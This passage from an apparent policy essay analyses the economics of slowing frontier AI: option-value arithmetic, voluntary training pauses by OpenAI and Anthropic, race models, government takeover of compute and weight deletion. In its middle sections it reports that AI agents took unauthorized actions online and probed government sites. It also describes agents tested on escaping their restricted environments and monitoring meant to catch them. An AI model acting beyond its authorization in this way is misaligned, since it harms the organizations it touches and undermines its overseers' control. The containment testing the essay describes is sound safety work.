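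They therefore want governments to build the ability to regulate now and leave heavy rules for later. Companies would report test results and safety measures to a government office, and the law would protect employees who warn the office of dangers. Governments would test advanced models, recruit experts and help companies protect model weights from theft. Agencies would define which models the rules cover, because they can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

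Building the ability to slow AI is a different decision from slowing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI development has a 20 percent chance of becoming dangerous enough to need slowing. If it does and nobody slows it, the loss is 100. Slowing it prevents that whole loss but causes a loss of 30. A government that slows AI today therefore loses 30 for certain, while one that can never slow it has an expected loss of 20. If these were the only choices, the government should leave AI alone.

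Now suppose the government can spend 2 on preparation and slow AI only if it receives a warning. If a warning always comes in time, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8. If it comes in time only half the time, the expected loss is 15, still less than 20, and the government should be willing to pay up to 7 for this ability. In both cases, the government should prepare now but not slow AI yet.

Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. The example limits spending to 7 percent of the loss, but for a catastrophe that could be far more than any government now spends on AI safety. Their argument holds only if a warning might come in time and preparation doesn't slow useful work.

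The most serious objection Winter and Bullock discuss is that a government prepared to intervene will start to see reasons to do so where there are none. In the example, slowing AI when it is safe causes a loss of 30, and preparation does more harm than good if the chance of this error, when AI is safe, is above about 21 percent. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that gathering information gives a government little power to abuse. They leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. This reduces the risk of abuse, but an agency that only gathers information can't stop a training run in an emergency.

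The theory also applies to laws that forbid regulation. In 2025 Congress considered banning the enforcement of state AI laws for up to ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It would have been hard to reverse and would have stopped states from acting on what they learned. Anyone who accepts Rinehart's reason for delaying regulation therefore has the same reason to delay a ban on it.

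### The request from inside the labs

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society "may need the option to buy time". They feared that AI systems would soon do AI research themselves and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced work. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed. The list later grew to 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of several companies.

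The statement asks for the ability to slow down, so people can support it without agreeing that AI should slow down now. Its signatories fear an irreversible step, a burst of automated research that nobody can control. Waiting would let governments and safety researchers learn how to oversee such systems and give them time to build defences. The signatories also explain that no company can gain this time by acting alone, because a company or country that slows down by itself falls behind its rivals. Race models deal with this drawback of slowing down.

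Developing these tools has risks too. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the statement but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. A tool that lets governments halt research everywhere is more powerful than a duty to report test results, so the objection about the hammer applies more strongly to it.

Two months later, one of the signatories, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for acting at once. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI, partly because progress had become so fast since the summer. The example in the previous section shows how such a change of mind can be consistent. With an even chance of a timely warning, preparing and waiting is better than slowing at once only if the probability of danger is below about 43 percent. A lower chance of a timely warning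 lowers that threshold. Someone who would have been content to prepare and wait in spring might therefore want to slow AI by autumn.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the simplest models' assumption that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting reveals whether a disaster was coming all along. If people can make the technology safer, waiting also gives them time to do so, but the extra time reduces the risk only if they use it for that work.

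AI companies have started to publish figures that could help outsiders decide whether to slow AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute. Publishing these figures doesn't slow AI development, and it lets governments and the public use the wait to learn what only the companies would otherwise know.

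In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits on AI development, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would not expire with time, so companies that wanted to continue would have a reason to pay for the research.

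A limit of this kind needs a good measure of how advanced a model is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity describes a model before the second stage of training, in which it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models in that stage. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, so their scores per piece are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version that bans any fall in perplexity for a few months. They think it would do some good but less than other ways of slowing AI, partly because companies could game the measure.

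Under Pachocki's plan, the companies would also be promising to restrain themselves. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit will last if the regulator wants what is best for society. Their proof doesn't cover a limit that firms set for themselves, because in their model a firm has more to gain from continuing than society does.

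## What does a pause in AI training keep open, and what does it cost?

A company that pauses AI training loses time, and how much that matters depends largely on what its rivals do meanwhile. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 although no law required it, which provides some evidence about what a pause achieves.

### What stops and what carries on

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing programs, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Engineers can interrupt either stage and lose only the work done since the last saved checkpoint. The checkpoint remains usable, but it loses value as training methods improve. After a year, the developers may prefer to start a new run rather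 than finish the old one.

Chips lose value as they age, even when idle. If a company's chips cost $10 billion and last five years, each idle week wastes about $38 million. The company can avoid much of this loss by using the chips for other work, such as serving customers or testing safety. It can also move its researchers to other projects, though some may leave for a rival during a long pause, and the company can't make them come back. Restarting training also doesn't restore a lead over competitors who kept going.

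Stopping training does not stop anyone from using existing models. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's delay leaves its current Claude models available. Any harm those models do is residual harm, meaning harm that still occurs after an emergency measure. To prevent it, a company would have to stop running the models, which is called inference. Developers also test new models and use them for research inside the company long before release, and halting training alone would not prevent a model from doing damage during a test.

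A company that pauses partway through a training run, rather than delaying the start, also has a partly trained model that thieves could copy.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused twice, each time after AI agents it was testing took unauthorized actions on the internet. After the first incident, in July, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research cluster wherever they might execute code, according to *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026), a brief report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. For two weeks from late July, it also halted reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release.

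A second reason emerged in early August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and was pausing some work on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both the July incident and the evidence about Astra.

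By then some of the training had resumed, but the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until OpenAI finished checking its safeguards. In a longer Yicai report, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Liu (2026) describes how the company used the time. It studied its models' behavior in smaller training runs and built a monitoring system that should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, which continues after the pause, adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but said that later releases would be delayed.

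These improvements did not prevent another incident on September 20. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI then stopped both the training and all inference of its most capable models. This time OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and then making further attempts to break its own defenses.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, at most eleven days after it stopped, and announced the resumption on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use both restarted, with no internet access during training. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown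 flaws, which OpenAI repaired, and a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool, whose developers have since issued updated versions.

OpenAI would not have found these flaws without testing. Most of that testing was what the theory calls learning by doing, on a small scale. A pause that stops all use of a model also stops researchers from studying it, so a company that wants to learn has to keep some systems running under tighter control.

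OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its condition. Reuters adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Some online commenters quoted by Liu suspected that a company could use a safety pause to explain away a disappointing training run, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

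The September incident shows that the summer's repairs were incomplete, though it can't show what would have happened without them. OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what people intend. Rojas reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety work, so the delay did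 not leave them idle.

Under an experimental rule, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the state of the art before letting it assist research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait gives Anthropic time to find faults in a model before using it to help build its successors.

In September, OpenAI had a specific gap to close and could test whether it had done so. Anthropic set a higher general standard of alignment and security, which makes it harder to say what result in January would justify a further delay.

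### How much time does six weeks buy?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a full six-week setback would erase about half of that lead.

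The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much smaller figure. Its median estimate is that the delay will put off dangerous AI capabilities by two or three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is starting one training run late but continuing the rest of its research, so the general advance of AI hardly slows.

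Amodei's figure measures what a company risks losing to its rivals, and Lifland's measures how much later the danger arrives for everyone. Neither measures the benefit Anthropic wanted, which was six more weeks to prepare for this model.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the group's forecasts because it recurs with every new model and affects the research that speeds up everything else. If Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

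Their deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align AI that far surpasses people, and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low.

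A leader that slows down alone can delay the most advanced AI by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose it is 12 months ahead. If it stops, its rival catches up after 12 months, and the most advanced AI is then 12 months behind where it would have been. If the leader instead works at half speed, the rival needs 24 months to catch up, but the leader makes 12 months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is again 12 months. The delay can be longer if rivals advance partly by copying the leader, because they slow down too.

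By Amodei's figures, American companies acting together could gain 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. That is less than the year or two Amodei wants at most, and far less than Lifland wants. Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan combines a slowdown in democratic countries with limits on chip exports to China and an attempt to coordinate with the Chinese government.

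Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This plan gives up part of the American lead for a chance of an agreement, and the size of that lead limits how long the talks can last. Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but that Trump said afterwards the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

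### What a rival does to the value of waiting

For Pindyck's widget firm, building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386. Suppose a rival may take the whole market during that year unless the firm builds first. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting is worth about $348, still more than building now. If it is above about 22 percent, the firm should build now. The price of widgets is as uncertain as before, but the firm is less likely to be able to use what it learns by waiting.

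Competition doesn't always have this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites earlier work by Weeds on research races, in which rivals may all hold back if the technology is uncertain enough, like marathon runners who keep pace with one another before the sprint. Tan's own model shows why the danger of a catastrophe may not encourage such patience.

The model has two rivals that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the intellectual work that people do. The first to deploy is the leader. Let *V* be the value of AGI if it is safe, *p* the probability that it is safe, and *I* the cost of deploying it. If it is unsafe, each side suffers damage *D*, whoever deployed it. The follower receives a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected results are:

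Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The second term is the same in both lines, because a catastrophe strikes both rivals. When one of them compares leading with following, it subtracts the second line from the first and the damage disappears:

Advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)pV − I.

Suppose AGI is worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower, costs the leader 10, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each side suffers damage of 200. The leader can then expect 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and the follower −40. Each rival therefore prefers to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If the damage doubles to 400, the leader expects −50 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 30.

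The next table shows how valuable AGI must be before deployment makes sense from three points of view, with the other figures unchanged.

| Damage to each side | To avoid coming second | For the leader's own expected gain | For both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", where a rival deploys despite an expected loss. Greater danger widens this region but does not change the race threshold. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its enemy is also deterred. The damage of war therefore counts only against striking first, so greater damage makes a first strike less attractive.

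### What the result depends on

The damage cancels only if a rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan also considers rivals that differ in safety. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes

pₒV − I + D(pₒ − pᵣ),

where pₒ is the chance that one's own AGI is safe and pᵣ the chance that the rival's is. If a company believes the figures are 80 and 70 percent, its advantage from leading rises from 30 to 50, and to 70 if the damage doubles. Danger then speeds up the race. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in the statements of AI executives who compete in order to keep less careful rivals from winning.

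The term can also be negative. Suppose the rival is several months behind, and researchers use those months to raise the chance of a safe result to 90 percent. The advantage of leading then falls to 10. If the damage doubles, it falls to −10, and the company should hold back. Tan's basic model excludes this case because it compares leader and follower at the same moment. Safety improves with time in the model, but a pause by one company never gives the world more time.

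The model also assumes that the rival will rush. In the example, a company that is sure its rival will wait should wait too, because waiting gives it 0 and deploying gives it −10. A company deploys only because it fears being second. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The comparison fits the example if AGI is worth 100, because deploying alone then brings an expected gain of 30. If AGI is worth 50, each company mainly lacks assurance that the other will wait, and neither would have a reason to break an agreement that both could verify.

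Tan is more pessimistic and expects voluntary pause agreements to fail because they don't change the payoffs. But Tan accepts that reliable monitoring would help while a rival is clearly far from AGI, since the leader could then wait without being overtaken. Near the end of the race, monitoring could backfire, because a company that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush to deploy first.

### Do the voluntary pauses contradict the model?

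Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. The AI companies' employees likewise wrote in July that no company could gain time by acting alone. OpenAI nevertheless stopped some training after each incident. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on common standards. Anthropic then delayed a training run, though it had not had an incident of its own.

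These decisions show that companies can choose to delay despite competition, but they are a weak test of Tan's prediction about AGI. The halts lasted weeks in a race where leads last months, and neither company gave up its place. Tan's model concerns a final decision that leaves the loser with nothing. A stronger test would be whether a company holds back even when it expects a rival to overtake it for good.

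The incidents also imposed costs on OpenAI that its rivals did not share. By October, it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to Reuters. Tan's model includes private costs like these, which don't cancel because only the leader bears them. In the example, if an unsafe deployment would cost the leader an extra 150, the race threshold rises from 12.5 to 50.

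Tan proposes creating such costs deliberately by having developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The penalty for an unsafe deployment would have to be twice the damage to each side, or 400 in this example, to raise the race threshold to the level that is best for both sides. Tan admits that nobody could deposit enough to match the ruin of the world, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold. Rivals could also agree to share the winnings. In the example, giving the follower about 44 percent has the same effect as the full penalty.

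### How long should a pause last?

Engineers can resume training after a pause as long as they keep the checkpoint and have chips to run it on. The company can recover its competitive position only if the pause sets it back by less than its lead. An American company pausing alone has a lead of a few months at most over its domestic rivals. A joint pause by American companies could last longer, but Amodei's figures suggest that China would catch up within a year.

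Within that limit, the length of the pause should depend on how quickly people are learning. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 200. Each two weeks of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault if it is still there, and engineers can repair whatever they find. Each two weeks of delay costs 4.

| Period of testing | Expected loss prevented | Cost of delay |
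|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | 2.5 | 4 |

The company should pause for four weeks, or six if the possible loss were 400. With the original loss of 200, even the first two weeks would not be worthwhile if a close rival raised the cost of each period to 12. They would also not be worthwhile if the tests had only a 10 percent chance of finding the fault, because they would then prevent an expected loss of 2 at a cost of 4.

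The example leaves out harm to others. A company that would bear only a quarter of the loss of 200 would gain just 2.5 from the first two weeks of a pause, so it would not pause at all, even though a four-week pause would be best for society. A regulator could correct this by requiring the tests, as it would under the adaptive speed limit.

Test results also have to be able to change what the company does next. A fixed restart date can end a pause before anyone has found the fault, or prolong it after testing has stopped being useful. A condition for restarting, such as OpenAI's in September, avoids both problems if outsiders can check that the company has met it. If the tests reveal a fault that nobody knows how to repair, the company should not resume training, and it must guard or destroy the checkpoint.

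## Can a government takeover of AI computing power be undone?

"Nationalizing compute" can mean anything from ordering a data centre to shut down for a week to taking permanent public ownership of the chips. A government can often end its control with a signature or a vote, although the officials who would have to approve this may no longer want to. Restoring the earlier situation is harder because investors, staff and customers will have changed their plans by then.

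### Four measures under one name

The mildest measure is an order to stop some or all of the work in a data centre, while the owner keeps the site. To undo this, the government withdraws the order and engineers restart the machines. The chips still work, but they are older. If they cost $10 billion and last five years, as in the earlier example, stopping all work for three months wastes $500 million of their value.

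A government can also direct how a data centre is used for a limited period. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 already allows something close to this. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). With enough such contracts, a government might fill a data centre with safety tests and leave no room for a training run. The government returns the data centre by letting the contracts end. The two sides then have to agree on what the government owes, and the owner has to check that nobody has copied a model or left a hidden way into the system.

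Buying shares makes the government a part-owner, with a claim on profits and perhaps a vote. It can reverse this by selling the shares to any willing investor, though it may have to sell a large holding slowly to avoid pushing down the price. Buying shares is the easiest of the four to undo, but a minority shareholder can't order the company to switch off its machines.

The last measure is to take ownership of the data centres or of the companies that run them. To return them to private ownership, the government needs a buyer with enough money, a price both sides accept and managers who can run the business. It may also need a new law. The former owners may have left the industry by then.

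An American president would find this last measure difficult today. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

### What owners lose if they fear another seizure

A firm that could build a data centre has a real option, as in Pindyck's factory example. Suppose the data centre costs $800 to build and next year will be worth $1,650 if demand for computing is high or $550 if it is low, with equal probability. The right to wait is then worth $386 today, the same as for the factory. The firm should spend no more than that this year to secure the option, for example by buying land and a grid connection.

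Now suppose the government has seized other data centres, and the firm thinks it may lose this one as soon as it is built. The firm builds only when demand is high, which is also when a government is most likely to want the chips. The table shows what the option is then worth for different amounts the government might pay.

| Chance of seizure | Government pays full market value | Government pays the construction cost | Government pays nothing |
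|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $386 | $348 | $311 |
| 25% | $386 | $290 | $199 |
| 50% | $386 | $193 | $11 |

If the land and the grid connection cost $250, a firm that doesn't fear seizure will buy them. At a 25 percent chance of seizure, it will still buy them if it expects to recover the construction cost, but not if it expects to recover nothing. The country then loses a data centre, but the loss is easy to overlook because construction never started.

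Returning the seized data centres does not repair this damage, because firms worry about the next seizure. A promise to pay full market value would remove that fear if firms believed it. But market value is hard to establish in an emergency, since the news that prompts a takeover may also change what the chips are worth.

Fear of seizure does harm sooner in computing than in industries whose equipment lasts for decades. If chips last five years, an owner who gets a data centre back after 26 months has lost more than two fifths of the chips' useful life. A country that wants to maintain its computing power has to keep replacing its chips, so it depends on investors' confidence every year.

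### Staff and customers who do not come back

A government can take over a building more easily than it can keep the engineers who work there. Some may object to working for the government, and others may get better offers from companies abroad. A new owner can hire replacements, but they need time to learn the systems.

Customers may stay away even if they preferred the old provider. Suppose a hospital group rents computing power from a company that charges $80,000 a year less than its closest competitor. A takeover forces the group to switch to the competitor. Switching back would cost $1 million, mostly to adapt and test software, while the savings are worth only $800,000 at an interest rate of 10 percent. The group therefore stays with the competitor after the takeover ends. Davis and Cairns found the same kind of gap between the prices at which a firm should open and close a project.

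The damage depends on what the government does. If it orders a company to stop operating, customers leave quickly, though most staff may wait for a restart if the company keeps paying them. If it directs how the company's computing power is used, staff stay busy but customers are displaced. Buying shares in the company may affect neither staff nor customers.

### Who decides whether to give it back?

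Arrow and Fisher's planner can assume that whoever decides later will have the same aims. A takeover makes this assumption doubtful. Decisions to expand, sell or shut down parts of a country's computing power pass from many separate owners and customers to a few officials, who also decide when the takeover ends. These officials would lose influence by ending it, while other people bear most of the cost of continuing. They may also sincerely believe that the danger is not over, and outsiders may lack the information to contradict them.

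Later officials may find new uses for the same power. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that left-wing Democrats are already considering how they could use the Trump administration's shareholdings for their own goals after the 2028 election.

The Defense Production Act shows that emergency powers sometimes end and sometimes spread. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the act's seven parts, letting its powers over prices, wages and requisition lapse. But Congress has reauthorized provisions of the act at least 53 times since 1950. Recent presidents have used what remains for vaccines, clean energy and mining. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties.

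Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap funding law, moved that date to December 11. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority in Congress to keep it, whereas without one its opponents need a majority to repeal it. Congress can still vote to renew the power, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that it will end.

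*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would let the president use the act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for at most a year, plus 180 days after a report to Congress. The limit on holding shares bought under the act is looser. Officials would only have to seek a sale "as soon as commercially feasible", taking national security into account, and the officials holding the shares would largely decide when a sale was feasible.

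### American railways and Italian industry

On December 26, 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson ordered a federal takeover of the country's railways. It took effect two days later. Shareholders still owned the railways, and a law of March 1918 provided for them to be compensated based on the railways' earlier earnings. The law also required federal control to end no later than 21 months after the peace treaty was ratified.

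In December 1918 William McAdoo, the first Director General of Railroads, asked Congress for another five years of government control. Railway unions supported a plan by the lawyer Glenn Plumb for permanent public ownership. Congress agreed to neither. It passed a law returning the railways to the companies on March 1, 1920, by 250 votes to 150 in the House and 47 to 17 in the Senate.

Even this return was incomplete. The same law gave federal regulators more power over rates and mergers. The government also needed years to settle its accounts with the companies, and the office of Director General still existed in 1926.

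Italy's takeover began as a bank rescue. In January 1933 Mussolini's government created the Istituto per la Ricostruzione Industriale (IRI), or Institute for Industrial Reconstruction, as a temporary body. Three large banks were in danger because the industrial shares they held had lost much of their value. IRI took over those shares and soon owned more than a fifth of the share capital of all Italian companies. It was supposed to reorganize the businesses and sell them.

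IRI did sell some of them, but few private investors could afford the largest. The banks couldn't take them back either, because new rules barred banks from owning industrial companies long-term. Meanwhile the government had begun to rearm and wanted Italy to rely less on imports, so it had a new use for steelworks and shipyards. In June 1937 it made IRI permanent. The government didn't put IRI into liquidation until 2000, more than half a century after the dictatorship ended.

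The railways had owners waiting to take them back, while IRI had to find buyers. The American law also tied federal control to the war, whereas IRI's purpose, "reconstruction", had no obvious end. Congress, which did not run the railways, decided on their return, but the Italian government both controlled IRI and decided whether to keep it.

The promised time limit probably mattered less than it seems. The United States had not ratified a peace treaty by March 1920, so the 21 months had not begun. But the law had made return the expected outcome, and McAdoo had to ask for more time.

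Two cases can't show which of these differences was decisive. Italy was also a dictatorship in a depression, and a democracy might have sold the companies sooner. Still, the comparison suggests that a government can return data centres more easily if it directs their use without taking ownership. Returning them could be difficult even then, because an emergency caused by AI may have no clear end like an armistice.

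### Washington as a shareholder

Since 2025 the US government has mostly chosen to buy shares. By November 2026 it held stakes in 40 companies (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). One of the earliest was a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which it bought in August 2025 for $8.9 billion. Much of that was grant money the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid.

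The stake gives the government little formal control over Intel. The government has no board seat and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Klaassen nevertheless regards the purchases as bids for control and criticizes them for lacking an exit strategy. After Intel reported strong first-quarter results, the stake was worth about $36 billion, and the government still had no plan to sell it, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*.

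The criticism is fair even though shares are easy to sell. A government that rescues a company can sell its shares when the company recovers, though it may keep them anyway, as Italy did. When a government buys shares to make the country less dependent on China, there is no equivalent time to sell unless it sets one in advance. Davidson's amendment would not set one for Intel, because its requirement to sell covers only shares bought under the Defense Production Act, and Intel's grants came from the CHIPS Act.

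The legal basis for the purchases is also in dispute. Intel shareholders have sued the company's board and the government. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, argues that earlier governments used the laws in question to provide grants, loans and subsidies, not to buy shares. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, finds that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its own stakes. If the courts agree with the critics, the courts could undo a purchase even if the government wants to keep it.

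Taylor-Kale, who oversaw industrial policy at the Pentagon until 2025, still thinks stakes can be useful where private investors leave gaps. The United States, for example, was once the main producer of rare earth magnets and now depends on China for them. CSIS adds that a government stake can attract other investors, and that substantial private investment followed the Intel purchase. Apparently, buying a passive stake doesn't have to scare investors the way a seizure would.

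Proposals for AI companies go much further. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and pay Americans a yearly dividend. The Trump administration has held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing, but it had made no decision when eWeek published *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest.

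Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize AI companies without paying their owners. He regards the companies' technology as a weapon of mass destruction and control over it as a question of sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but it no longer contains the requisition power his plan would need. Seizure without payment would also do the most damage to future investment, as the last column of the table shows. Ackerman might accept that damage, since fewer new data centres would also slow AI development.

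The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both outright government ownership and minority stakes. It argues that officials would choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition is a better way to decide this. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Both are easier to adjust than ownership, but neither would let a government stop a dangerous system within hours.

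Much depends on what public ownership is supposed to achieve. Wu distinguishes mechanisms that share AI's economic gains from those that strengthen public oversight. A fund that pays dividends might share the gains without strengthening oversight. It could even weaken oversight. CSIS warns that a government's interests as an investor can conflict with its duties as a regulator. A government that expects a large dividend from AI companies has a financial reason not to halt their work.

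Omarova (2026) argues that the success of public investment depends on the design of the institution that manages it, and compares sovereign wealth funds, development banks and state holding companies. IRI was a state holding company, a form well suited to running businesses for decades, which is a drawback when a takeover is meant to be temporary.

### The case for taking over compute

The best argument for a takeover is that it can stop uses of AI that a pause in training cannot, such as an attack on computer networks by a model already in use.

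Governments can sometimes restrict an AI model through its developer. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, eWeek reports. A senior Pentagon official has since threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. But a developer can't switch off a stolen copy of its model that runs on somebody else's chips, or a model whose weights anyone can download. The owner of the data centre running the model can, and a government with control over the data centre can order the shutdown.

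Control over compute also lets a government put the chips to better use. In a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, for example, it could use them to find and repair the flaws that the attackers exploit. It can also halt all the companies in a country at once. In Tan's model, each company deploys because it fears that a rival will do so first. A stop order that covers every large data centre in the country removes the fear of domestic rivals, but not of foreign ones.

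A takeover does not reach chips in other countries or models small enough to run on an office computer, so the harm they do is residual harm. A takeover is also a blunt measure, because the same data centre may serve a hospital and an attacker, and officials who can't tell the two workloads apart have to stop both or neither.

All these benefits come from controlling how the chips are used, which a government can do through temporary orders. Ownership becomes more attractive if the danger lasts for years, because a company whose data centres stand idle under repeated orders earns nothing from them and has little reason to maintain them. Buying them at full market value would then be fairer to the owners than letting the company go bankrupt, and would discourage other investors less. The government should buy the data centres only if it is prepared to keep them for good, because it may never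 find a buyer.

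## What is lost when an AI model's weights are deleted?

Deleting the last copy of a model's weights destroys that exact model, along with any evidence that only it could provide. The developer still has the training data, the code and the knowledge of how to build something similar, so it can recover most of the model's abilities by paying to train a new one. Deletion protects other people only if no other copies exist, and the developer may be unable to confirm that.

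### The price of a replacement

Most of the cost of a new model comes from finding out how to build it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, producing training data and other research. Final runs took about 23 percent of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. A company that deletes a model keeps what it learned from its experiments, so it can train a replacement for far less than the whole project cost.

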